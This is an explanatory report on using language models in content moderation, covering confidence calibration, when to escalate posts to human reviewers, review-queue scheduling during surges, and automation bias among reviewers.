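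A platform can also test variations of a post instead of running the same post through the system repeatedly. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) describes a method that compares paired versions of a message, including versions that mix languages, and defers to a person when the moderation system treats them differently.

The most informative sign that a model may be wrong is an explicit answer of "not enough evidence" or "definition unclear", because it includes a reason. But models seldom give these answers. In Bachar and colleagues' video data, they did so in fewer than 5% of cases and were wrong in 10–20%, so most errors came with a plain yes or no.

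### Calibration doesn't find the errors

Hu's benchmark tests six general-purpose open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. All six models were overconfident. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds by a constant fitted on labelled cases. The constant for Llama-3.1-8B was 9, which turns a probability of 0.99 into about 0.62. Across the six models, temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to between a sixth and a third of its original size.

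Recalibrating the scores means that a post at a threshold of 0.9 has roughly a 90% chance of being classified correctly. It doesn't change the order of the posts, however, so if a platform reviews the least certain 20%, reviewers get the same posts as before. For every model tested, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability but worse at ranking posts by how likely the model was to be wrong.

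Rescaling can also have abrupt effects when scores are bunched together. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes a test on maths problems with an acceptance threshold of 0.90. Recalibration lowered the highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, and the share of answers accepted without review fell from 73% to zero.

Researchers often measure ranking by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the signal rates a randomly chosen wrong answer from the model as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A signal that does no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. AUROC doesn't depend on any threshold or on how common errors are, which makes it convenient for comparing signals. But it also means that when errors are rare, a signal with a high AUROC can still send reviewers mostly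 correct answers.

The models in Hu's main comparison are now old. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, asked 14 recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to state the probability that a comment was toxic. The average gap between probability and outcome ranged from 0.05 to 0.19. Some of these models may be quite well calibrated, but the test's 56 comments are too few to rank them reliably.

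### A second model that predicts the first one's errors

Since each signal fails in its own way, Bachar and colleagues combine them. They train a small statistical model, here called the error predictor, to estimate the probability that the LLM's answer is right. It is a ridge regression, a weighted sum of the token-probability measures, the stated confidence and the two "inconclusive" answers, with a penalty on large weights. If the estimate falls below a threshold, usually near 0.5, the post goes to a reviewer.

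They tested it on two datasets. The first has 1,680 English texts from OpenAI, labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence, and each text-category pair counts as a separate case. The second has 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, with categories for violence and military conflict; drugs, alcohol and tobacco; and children's content. The comparison methods each apply a threshold to a single signal.

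When gpt-4o-mini moderated the texts, the error predictor had an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best single signal. Expected cost fell from $132 to $38, and escalations fell from 331 to 148.

These results are good, but the dollar figures make them look better than they are. We can calculate what reviewers received from the published accuracy scores. The test set had 900 cases, and the LLM was wrong on 150 of them. The margin rule escalated 117 of those errors along with 214 correct answers. The error predictor escalated slightly fewer errors (105) but only 43 correct answers, which cut needless reviews by four-fifths.

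The $38 is also a net figure, because the formula credits savings for caught errors. Suppose instead that each missed error costs the platform 1 and each review 0.64 (the ratio given earlier), and that reviewers are always right. Trusting the LLM every time then costs 150, the margin rule 245 and the error predictor 140. The predictor is far cheaper than the margin rule, but only 7% cheaper than having no reviewers. A threshold chosen to minimise this simpler total might do better. Reviews would also be easier to justify if an error cost more than the lost business that Bachar and colleagues count.

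Gains on the videos were mixed. Expected cost fell from $37 to $22 with gpt-4o-mini but stayed at $36 with Qwen3-14B. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it fell from $51 to $40, but AUROC also fell, from 0.75 to 0.68. The system escalated only 20 videos in that case, while the LLM was wrong on 45, so at least 25 errors were not escalated.

When Bachar and colleagues removed one group of inputs at a time, token probabilities mattered more than any other group for most models. Leaving out stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5–15%. Asking the LLM to reason step by step before answering worsened the results because it inflated confidence and harmed calibration, so the reported results all use direct answers. This limits how well the method transfers to reasoning models, especially those whose providers hide token probabilities.

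There are other reasons to be cautious about the results, which nobody independent of Zefr appears to have repeated. The test sets are small, with about 900 text cases and 300 videos, and the team discarded some correct answers and set the number of errors. The LLMs are also several generations old, and a stronger model makes fewer errors, which leaves the predictor fewer examples to learn from. The general approach seems sound, but a platform would have to train and test its own version for each model, and probably again after each policy change.

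### When people would disagree too

Bachar and colleagues treat one label as correct for each case. Some posts may not have a single correct label, because competent people who read the same rule and the same post still disagree. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, try to detect these posts.

In one method, five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano judge the same post. Each is prompted to emphasise a different concern: harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each copy decides whether to keep or remove the post and writes a justification. Software then measures how similar the five justifications are in meaning. Combining this similarity with the verdicts gives four patterns. The table shows how 1,000 items from a public hate-speech dataset fell into these patterns, and how much the dataset's human annotators disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

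| Justifications | Verdicts | Items | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | At least four of five agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | At least four of five agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |

Wawer and Chudziak are most interested in the last pattern, in which the copies raise the same considerations but reach opposite verdicts. This may reflect a conflict of values. In one example, a commenter complains that "these people" have lost touch with reality and are destroying what "we" built. The copies that focused on harm and community norms voted to remove the comment, while those that focused on free expression and law voted to keep it. The human annotators were also sharply divided.

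Wawer and Chudziak tested whether the patterns could identify the quarter of items with the most human disagreement. The patterns reached an AUROC of 0.72, against 0.61 to 0.68 for five methods that needed no training on human disagreement, including stated confidence and repeated sampling. A model trained on 200 labelled items reached 0.73. The patterns' advantage over the five methods disappeared when all five copies received the same prompt instead of different perspectives. It persisted when Wawer and Chudziak repeated the test with two other LLMs.

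The improvement from 0.68 to 0.72 is modest, and simply measuring how different the justifications were was enough to score 0.68. Only 238 of the 1,000 items reached four-to-one agreement among the copies, so a platform that escalated the rest would send three-quarters of this sample to reviewers. The theory also doesn't fit the second row very well. Wawer and Chudziak suggest automating cases where both reasons and verdicts match, but humans disagreed more on those cases than on ones where the copies agreed for different reasons, though with 41 items that difference could be chance.

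Predicting where people will disagree is different from predicting where the LLM will be wrong, and Yadav's results show that a signal can be good for one and useless for the other. He audited a cheap, unnamed commercial model on 142,658 news-site comments. The model's confidence didn't help find comments that divided human raters (AUROC 0.46), and it was often very high for sarcastic remarks on which people disagreed. But it was the best practical signal for deciding which automatic actions to escalate in order to save money.

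Yadav's costs explain the contradiction. He sets a missed violation at 5, a wrongful removal at 1 and a review at 0.5. If half the raters call a comment toxic, and that share is treated as the probability of a violation, removing the comment has an expected cost of 0.5, the same as a review. Escalating it therefore saves nothing, and a platform can remove it automatically even though people are evenly split. A review saves most when one rater in six calls the comment toxic, because removing it and leaving it up then each have an expected cost of 0.83.

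That seems wrong to many people because the cost rule treats a 50–50 split among raters as a 50% chance of error. If half the raters think a joke is acceptable, there may be no correct answer for a reviewer to find. The reason to involve a person is then that someone accountable should make the choice, which the cost rule doesn't take into account. A platform that accepts this reason needs to escalate contested posts separately, using a signal tested against human disagreement.

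Such signals may not transfer well. Yadav found a better signal by asking the model separate questions about insults, threats, obscenity and so on, then averaging its uncertainty over the answers. This raised AUROC from 0.46 to 0.75. On the hate-speech dataset that Wawer and Chudziak used, though with a different sample, the AUROC was only 0.52.

### Who should receive each kind of case?

A single "uncertain" queue mixes cases that need different people. If evidence is missing, the post should go to someone who can get it, such as a reviewer who can see the whole conversation or knows about the local events. Sometimes only the user has the missing fact, and then it makes more sense to ask the user than to have another reviewer guess. Bachar and colleagues would send these cases to senior reviewers, but seniority helps with difficult judgments, not with missing facts such as who "these people"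 refers to in a post.

If the policy is unclear, the case should go to the staff who write it. Suppose a rule bans "promoting" a drug and a thousand users post reviews of a newly legal cannabis shop. Individual reviewers will decide these cases inconsistently. The policy staff can settle them all with one clarification and add it to the LLM's prompt the same day. Bachar and colleagues propose this route for "definition unclear" answers. They show that the two inconclusive answers help predict errors, but they don't test whether the LLM chooses the right one of the two.

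Disagreement over values is the hardest to route. If 60% of trained reviewers would remove a post, two reviewers chosen at random would reach different verdicts 48% of the time. Two panels of five, each deciding by majority, would still differ 43% of the time. A panel brings in more perspectives and its split vote is worth recording, but it doesn't make the outcome much more predictable. Someone with authority over the rules has to decide which value takes priority in cases of that type and publish the decision so that users can object. People from the affected communities should have a say before that decision.

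Some of these disagreements don't need one answer for everybody. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (Gajewska, Wawer and colleagues, 2026) proposes filters that learn from what each user flags, with separate tolerances for insults, violence and other features. This works for content that some people would rather not see, but it's less suited to a threat or a false accusation, which can hurt its target even if the target has filtered it out.

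The three causes are hard to distinguish using the model's output. Annotators might disagree about the complaint about "these people" because they weigh free speech differently, or because they imagined different groups. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that their method can't distinguish these explanations, and that the written justifications may be rationalisations. A sensible procedure would first look for missing context, which is easiest to investigate, then check whether the rule covers the case, and treat the disagreement as a conflict of values only if it persists.

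### Guaranteeing a level of agreement

A platform may want a guarantee about the verdicts it automates, for example that people would agree with at least 90% of them. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a method that provides such a guarantee mathematically. The method works with any confidence score, as long as disagreement with humans tends to increase as confidence falls.

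The platform collects a random sample of cases with human labels, 500 in most of the experiments. It then tries progressively lower thresholds, starting at about 0.999. At each threshold, it counts how often the model disagrees with the humans on the cases above it, and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, allowing for sampling error. It stops when this limit exceeds the permitted rate and uses the last threshold that passed.

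Suppose 200 sampled cases lie above a threshold and the model disagrees with people on 10 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 5%, but the upper limit for the true rate, at 90% confidence, is just under 8%. The threshold passes if the platform requires 90% agreement but fails if it requires 95%, even though agreement in the sample was exactly 95%.

This allowance mattered when Jung and colleagues tested the method on a different task, predicting which of two summaries people would prefer. With a target of 90% agreement, the method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, choosing the lowest threshold that met the target in the sample succeeded in 47.5% of trials. The version with the guarantee answered 55.7% of cases and abstained on the rest. It used a cascade, in which cheaper models judged the cases they could and passed the others to stronger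 models.

To get a better confidence score, Jung and colleagues show the model a few past choices by each of several annotators and average its predictions across the annotators. On a set of chatbot conversations, human annotators agreed less on the cases where the system abstained than on those it answered, which suggests that it was abstaining on the more subjective cases.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that are harder to meet in moderation. The labelled sample has to resemble future cases. The method still worked when Jung and colleagues tested it on answers from chatbots absent from the sample, but spammers deliberately change their posts to get past a filter, which is a harsher test. The method also treats the majority of annotators as correct, so a model could meet the target by agreeing with a majority that misreads a minority's dialect. The promised rate is an average over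 all automated cases, and some groups may fare much worse. The threshold may also be too low, and the experiments allowed a one-in-ten chance of this.

A platform could also satisfy the guarantee with a model that catches no violations. The model in the earlier example flagged nothing but was right 99.5% of the time, so it would pass easily. The platform would need a separate guarantee for removals, based on a labelled sample of proposed removals, and a measure of the violations it misses. Jung and colleagues' experiments did not involve moderation and used models from 2024, so they provide little evidence of how many posts a platform could moderate automatically this way.

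### Errors made with full confidence

Even a valid guarantee of 90% agreement permits one automated verdict in ten to be wrong, and any such errors are ones the model was confident about, because only confident verdicts are automated. In Hu's results, the best-performing model was wrong on 13.6% of all items and on 4.4% of the half about which it was most confident. For the worst-performing model, the figures were 46.4% and 33% respectively.

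Suppose a model scores every post containing a certain slur at 0.99, including posts by people who have reclaimed the word, and the system removes them all without review. Raising the threshold for automatic removal to 0.98 wouldn't send any of these posts to reviewers. Raising it above 0.99 would, but reviewers would also receive every correctly removed post with the same score. Their verdicts on other posts wouldn't reveal the problem either.

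Random audits can reveal a system's errors if they include automatic decisions at every score. Preferably, auditors should not see the model's verdict. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using human labels to check for high-confidence errors, and warns against treating confidence diagnostics as proof that an answer is correct.

The sample has to be fairly large. If auditors check 300 confident removals and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. A platform that makes a million such removals a day might be making 10,000 mistakes daily. A purely random sample also contains few posts from small groups. For example, a language with 1% of the removals would supply about three of the 300. Auditors can draw an extra 300 from that language and give each one less weight when they estimate the overall rate.

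Once an audit finds a cluster of confident errors, the platform can send posts of that type to reviewers regardless of score until it has fixed the model. In the example, it would escalate every post with the reclaimed word, including those scored at 0.99.

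## What happens when there are too few reviewers?

Sending every post with the reclaimed word to reviewers gives them more work, and they may already have too much. The cost rule uses a fixed cost *r* for each review, as if a reviewer were always available. When no reviewer is available, the new case has to wait and makes later cases wait longer.

Suppose a platform's fixed thresholds normally send 900 posts an hour to reviewers, who can handle 1,000. Then riots break out in a large city, and escalations rise to 1,200 an hour. The backlog grows by 200 posts an hour. If reviewers always take the oldest case first, waiting times grow as follows:

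| Hours since the surge began | Posts waiting | Wait for a new post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 1,600 | 1 hour 36 minutes |
| 24 | 4,800 | 4 hours 48 minutes |
| 120 | 24,000 | 24 hours |

If the surge lasts eight hours, the delays continue for another 16, because reviewers can reduce the backlog by only 100 posts an hour. If absences or staff cuts reduced capacity to 700 posts an hour, the usual 900 escalations an hour would also add 200 posts an hour to the backlog.

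Eight hours into the surge, a new post that gets half its views in the first 90 minutes will have reached half its audience before anyone reviews it. If people stop looking at posts after a day, from the sixth day every verdict comes too late to prevent harm. The platform would do better to leave 200 posts an hour to the model and review the other 1,000 promptly. Fixed thresholds can't do this because they depend only on the model's score.

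Waits can be long even when reviewers keep up on average, so a platform that wants quick reviews has to pay for some idle time. In *QUEST*, a paper from Facebook, Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe a simulator that replays past cases and reviewers' schedules so that managers can test a change before making it. In one small example, they moved a queue of cases to reviewers in Texas who had 1,660 working hours available. The work rose from 1,601 hours to 1,653, or about 3%, but the average time from a case's arrival to its verdict rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. The reviewers' spare time had fallen from 59 hours to 7, which left them little chance to catch up after a busy spell.

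### Is this post worth the wait?

Lykouris and Weng include the review queue in the decision to escalate. In their model, at most one post arrives in each period, which could be an hour or a fraction of a second. The software first classifies the post, either leaving it up or removing it immediately, and then decides whether to admit it to the review queue. Whenever a reviewer is free, the software schedules the next case. The initial classification stands unless a reviewer reverses it.

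The software can identify a post's type, such as its topic and format, but not whether the post is harmful. Suppose that 20% of the posts of one type do 6 units of harm an hour and the other 80% do 1 unit of good. Leaving such a post up does an expected 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 units of harm an hour, while removing it forgoes an expected 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units of good. The software therefore removes the post, even though it is probably harmless. If people would have viewed the post for 100 hours, the expected loss without a review is 80 units, which an immediate review would avoid.

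The software multiplies this loss by a small weight and admits the post if the result is at least the number of posts of the same type already waiting. Lykouris and Weng set the weight at 1 divided by the square root of (number of types × longest lifetime), where a post's lifetime is the time during which people view it. With four types and a longest lifetime of 100 hours, the weight is 1/20. The software therefore admits a post with an expected loss of 80 units if no more than four of its type are waiting, since 80/20 = 4. For a type with an expected loss of 20 units, the limit is one.

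When the queue for human review is long, adding one more case delays many others before reviewers catch up, so only posts with a lot at stake are worth adding. A rule based on queue length therefore becomes stricter during a surge and relaxes afterwards, without anyone having to predict the surge.

To choose the next post for review, the software multiplies the number of waiting posts of each type by the number a reviewer can check in an hour. It then takes the oldest post of the type with the highest product. If 30 texts are waiting and a reviewer can check 60 an hour, the product is 1,800. For 80 videos at 20 an hour it is 1,600, so a text goes next. This step doesn't use severity directly, but types with more at stake can build up longer queues and so get more reviews.

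### What the guarantee covers

Lykouris and Weng judge a rule by its regret, the average extra loss per period compared with an idealised system. In the idealised system, the arrival times of posts and the number of reviewers working are known in advance, and cases never wait. It has no more reviewers than the real system, so it must also leave some posts unreviewed.

For a fixed admission rule, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to the posts' lifetime. The proof uses a platform that receives one post per period but can review only one every two periods. If it reviews nothing, every post incurs its full expected loss. If it sends everything to review, the queue grows until almost every post expires before its turn, so the loss approaches the same level. The idealised system reviews half the posts on time and incurs half that loss.

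With the queue-based rule, regret grows no faster than the square root of the longest lifetime. If posts stay relevant for 100 times as long, the worst case for a fixed rule becomes 100 times as bad, while the limit for the queue-based rule rises only tenfold. Lykouris and Weng also show that no rule in a broad class can beat square-root growth in every setting. But the bound doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch any particular share of harmful posts, because even the idealised system loses a great deal on a platform with hardly any reviewers.

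They also tested the rule in a simulation with two types of post and 500,000 periods. Nine reviewers worked for 4,000 periods, then two for the next 1,000, and the pattern repeated. On average, the reviewers could review about 63% of posts. The simulation compared the queue-based rule with five alternatives: review nothing, review everything, review only the first type, review only the second, or follow a plan that adjusted admissions to the known arrival rates and staffing but ignored the actual queue. The queue-based rule's regret stayed close to zero for lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods, while the alternatives' regret generally rose in proportion to the lifetime.

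The plan did badly even though it was made with the staff rota known in advance, probably because it filled the reviewers' time completely and left them no spare time to clear the backlog when several posts happened to arrive close together. However, all the data were invented, and the queue-based rule was given the exact distribution of harm within each type at the start, which no platform knows.

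The assumption that reviewers see a post's true harm matters more when they are short of time. Suppose they rush through all 1,200 cases an hour and their error rate rises from 5% to 15%. They decide 1,020 cases correctly. At their normal pace, they would review 1,000 cases and decide 950 correctly. If the moderation algorithm is right on 70% of the remaining 200, the total is 1,090. Rushing makes the results worse, but in Lykouris and Weng's model it would count as an improvement. Lykouris and Weng acknowledge this limitation and leave open how to schedule cases when reviewers differ in skill.

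The model also assumes that a post does the same harm in every period of its lifetime. If most views come in the first hour, a review after that is worth much less, and reviewers should perhaps skip an old case in favour of a new one.

The model also does not allow milder actions, such as limiting how far a doubtful post spreads while it waits. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) studies software that combines different interventions and adjusts them based on their measured effects. In simulations, this approach had the lowest overall losses in both scenarios tested and recovered much better from an outside shock than the alternatives.

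### The posts that nobody checks

The discussion so far has assumed that the software already has accurate information about how harmful each type of post tends to be. In practice it has to learn this from reviewers' verdicts, but it receives verdicts only on the posts it escalates. Statisticians call this problem selective labels. If the software wrongly treats a type of post as harmless and never escalates it, it will receive no verdicts that could correct the mistake.

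*Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) presents the decision to ask a reviewer as a choice between exploration and exploitation, because a review gives the system more information but adds to the workload. The usual remedy is to be optimistic about types of content with few verdicts by assuming that reviewing them is as valuable as the evidence allows. The estimate of that value becomes more accurate as verdicts accumulate.

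Lykouris and Weng show how optimism can fail when reviewers are scarce. In their example, text posts are harmful half the time and people view them for 10,000 periods. Videos are harmful 95% of the time, but people view them for only 1,000 periods. A wrong decision about a text post therefore does more damage than a wrong decision about a video, even by the most optimistic estimate for the video. The admission rule lets the text queue grow to at least 35 posts and the video queue to only about eight. Text posts and videos take equally long to review, so the scheduler always picks from the longer queue, and no video reaches a reviewer.

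In a simulation of 100,000 periods, about 38,000 videos arrived and reviewers saw none of them. Without any verdicts, the software's estimate of the videos' harm stayed at zero, and it left them all up, although roughly 36,000 would have been harmful. Ten verdicts would have been enough for a person to notice the pattern.

The solution is to reserve some reviews for learning. A post qualifies if the software doesn't yet have enough evidence to determine whether posts of its type do more harm than good on average. It goes into a separate queue that holds one post at a time, and the next free reviewer takes it. Reviewing one video prevents little harm by itself, but the verdict improves decisions about thousands of later videos. Once the evidence is clear, the type no longer qualifies, so these reviews take up a shrinking share of reviewers' time. With this addition, the software learned early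 that videos were harmful. The advantage depends on the example, however, because optimism alone got enough videos reviewed when people viewed them for nearly as long as texts.

A simpler option is to set aside a fixed share of reviewers to label posts. Lykouris and Weng object that a fixed share can't adapt to changes in traffic and may waste capacity. Their objection seems right for types of post that the software already rates as uncertain. But posts that a classifier misclassifies with high confidence would never qualify for the learning queue, so a platform also needs random audits.

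Neither does much to reduce the backlog, but suspending both during a surge would be a mistake if the event behind the surge also brings new kinds of post. The model would then get the fewest verdicts on unfamiliar material when they would be most useful.

Makhijani and colleagues describe how Facebook in 2021 sent human reviewers a sample of the content that its classifiers had flagged, chosen by content type, number of views and score. In their simulation, larger samples led to fewer misclassifications of high-severity content. But because the sample included only flagged content, it couldn't reveal what the classifiers had missed.

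### Who goes first?

A platform with a backlog also has to decide which cases to review first. Meta replaced a largely chronological order with a ranking by severity, spread and likelihood of violation, and two of its older papers describe how such a ranking can work. Makhijani and colleagues define the value of a review as the bad experiences it prevents relative to the effort it takes. A simple version uses the post's predicted views, its severity and the review time. The system can update the order while posts wait, for example when a post that nobody was sharing an hour ago goes viral.

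*Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) addresses a different problem. Meta uses many risk models, and a score of 0.8 may mean different things depending on which model produced it. The method rescales each model's scores using reviewers' verdicts, then takes the highest rescaled score as the estimate of severity. It keeps updating the scales because, according to the paper, trends in violations change which models are reliable. It also uses optimistic estimates for score ranges with few verdicts, so it could in principle develop the same blind spot as in the video example.

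The method ranks posts by adding a constant to their predicted future views and multiplying the sum by their estimated severity. The constant has a large effect on posts with small audiences. Suppose a threat has a severity of 100 and one predicted view, while a mildly misleading post has a severity of 1 and 4,000 predicted views. Without a constant, the threat scores 100 and the misleading post 4,000. With a constant of 50, the threat scores 5,100 and the misleading post 4,050, so reviewers see the threat first.

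Any strict ranking can leave some cases waiting indefinitely. If the same reviewers work on two queues, they may never reach the lower-priority one. Makhijani and colleagues tested one remedy, which is to raise a case's priority as it waits. In their simulation, fewer cases missed their deadline, but the most urgent ones took longer. Another remedy is to give each group of queues a percentage of reviewers' time.

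One study compared strict ranking with splitting reviewers' time by percentage across three groups of queues, called A, B and C, where A and C held most of the valuable cases. Strict ranking in the order A, B, C prevented more harm when reviewers were scarce. With more reviewers, it was better to give A and C together 60% of the time and B 40%. This may be because the ranking put B ahead of the more valuable cases in C. The order A, C, B might have done just as well as the split.

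Meta still listed the same three ranking factors in November 2024, without stating how it weighs them. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) gives posts about terrorism and suicide as examples of urgent cases. A low-ranked post may get an automated decision instead of a long wait. According to VentureBeat's *Facebook's redoubled AI efforts won't stop the spread of harmful content*, Facebook product manager Ryan Barnes expected the company to automate more where violations were less severe and not viral.

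Ranking by reach probably puts small language communities at a disadvantage, because even their most popular posts have few viewers. If reviewers rarely see these posts, the model also gets few verdicts to learn from and stays less accurate in those languages. Guaranteeing each language a share of reviewers' time would reduce both problems, although some posts with larger audiences would wait longer.

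## Do reviewers trust automated recommendations too much?

When cases pile up, reviewers can clear them fastest by accepting whatever the model suggests, but this defeats the purpose of the review, which is to catch the model's mistakes. Psychologists call this habit automation bias, the tendency to act on an automated recommendation, or on the absence of one, despite contrary evidence.

It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, the review screen suggests "hate speech: remove" beside a joke between friends, and the reviewer clicks "confirm". In an error of omission, a person misses something because the system didn't point it out. A reviewer who receives a video with a flag for nudity in the second minute may check that minute and overlook a threat in the ninth. (Posts that never reach a reviewer are a separate problem.)

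A mistake counts as automation bias only if the person would have got the case right without the automated advice. To show that, an experiment needs a comparison group without the advice, and some of the best-known experiments don't have one.

### The simulated cockpit

The distinction between the two kinds of error comes from aviation research. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, asked whether people watch their instruments less carefully when a computer also monitors the readings. Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

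Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to respond to 100 events by pressing the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

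| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students using an automated aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to announce, while students without the aid missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though accurate instruments on the same screen contradicted these instructions.

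The aid still improved results, because it was right about the other 88 events. But a student who always followed it would have scored 88, and the average student who had it scored 88.67. On average, students corrected about 5.6 of its 12 mistakes and got about five events wrong where it was right. A platform whose reviewers worked like this could let the model decide every case and get almost as many correct decisions.

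The students actually underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Those who thought it erred more often did make fewer mistakes, and those who felt they could hand responsibility to it made more.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which professional pilots saw a false engine fire message. Virtually all of them shut down the engine, even though the experimenters had reminded them before the flight of five other signs of a fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. Asking reviewers whether they check the model's suggestions is therefore a poor way to find out whether they do.

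### Radiologists and crowd workers

Later experiments tested AI advice instead of cockpit alarms. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a suggestion, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

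| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are very large, but they combine the benefit of correct advice with the harm of wrong advice. If very experienced radiologists would have rated 70% of the scans correctly alone, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 25 percentage points and correct ones raised it by about 12. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the AI was simulated, so the result shows how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice and may not carry over to a tool in daily use.

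A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, provides the missing comparison by having nine readers each examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans where the AI raised a false alarm as unremarkable when they worked without it, but only 23% when they saw the alarm. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each figure is based on 30 readings, so false alarms may influence very experienced readers more than these results suggest.

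*Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports that readers made more omission errors when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. Their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers the AI had missed less often and for less time, which suggests that some readers never examined them properly, rather than seeing them and deferring to the AI.

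Few people who check AI output have a radiologist's training. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people from Prolific, a website where people do short tasks for pay, to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, but only the last seven counted towards the results. The figure was wrong in four of those seven.

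On average, participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly. Accepting every figure would have scored 43% and rejecting every figure 57%, so they were doing more than copying the AI. They caught 82% of the errors where the AI garbled a number and about 77% of those where it took a number from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule for what counts as a valid figure. If moderators are similar, they'll easily notice when a flag quotes words the user never wrote, but often miss when the model has misapplied an exception in the policy.

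We can't tell whether the 31% reflects automation bias, because everyone in this experiment saw AI suggestions and there was no comparison group. The results for one table suggest a simpler explanation, which is that participants may have found the rules hard. The AI's figure for that table was right, but only people who knew a technical distinction between two ways of measuring emissions could tell. Only 21% of participants judged it correctly, so most of them rejected good advice.

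### When people distrust the machine

People can also trust automated advice too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes this as the opposite of automation bias. Much of the interest in it goes back to a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues. It found, as Beck and colleagues summarise it, that people turn against an algorithm after they see it make mistakes, even if it does better than humans overall.

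Whether people trust a system too much or too little seems to depend partly on which mistakes they see and when. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on a system if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. They didn't find this effect in their own experiment, where the first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. Both groups treated the next seven almost identically. Three examples may be too few to change people's existing opinions.

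In the first section's example, more than two-thirds of the model's flags were wrong. A reviewer who works through those flags sees many errors every day and may start to dismiss flags too quickly, including correct ones. But the same reviewer never sees the violations the model missed, so nothing reduces their confidence in the unflagged parts of a case, and they could be too relaxed about those.

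The right amount of suspicion depends on how often the model is wrong. Beck and colleagues surveyed some of their participants about their attitudes to AI a week before the task. The sceptics let fewer errors through and, although they also rejected more correct figures, were more accurate overall. The experiment favoured sceptics because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. Suppose a sceptic catches 80% of a model's errors and wrongly rejects 20% of its correct answers, while a more trusting colleague catches 60% and wrongly rejects 5%. With Beck and colleagues' mix of right and wrong suggestions, the sceptic gets 20% of cases wrong and the colleague 25%. If the model errs in only 5% of cases, the sceptic still gets 20% wrong, but the colleague gets only about 7% wrong.

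Trust can also depend on whom the advice concerns. Researchers in public administration use the term "selective adherence" for people's tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 posts in a majority dialect and 100 in a minority dialect that reviewers associate with aggression. If reviewers overturn 70 of the flags in the majority dialect and 40 in the minority dialect, they wrongly remove 30 posts in the first and 60 in the second, although the model made the same number of mistakes in both. A manager who looks only at the overall figures sees reviewers overturning 55% of wrong flags and may conclude that they are exercising independent judgment.

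Advice may also reduce prejudice. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) describes a parole exercise with 48 non-experts. Participants showed less sex and ethnic bias when they received both balanced recommendations and a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias than when they decided alone.

### Do crowd workers exaggerate the problem?

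Crowd workers earn more if they finish quickly, and a wrong answer about a stranger's emissions table has almost no consequences for them. They might accept bad advice because they don't care, in which case we would learn little from the results about people whose jobs depend on the decision.

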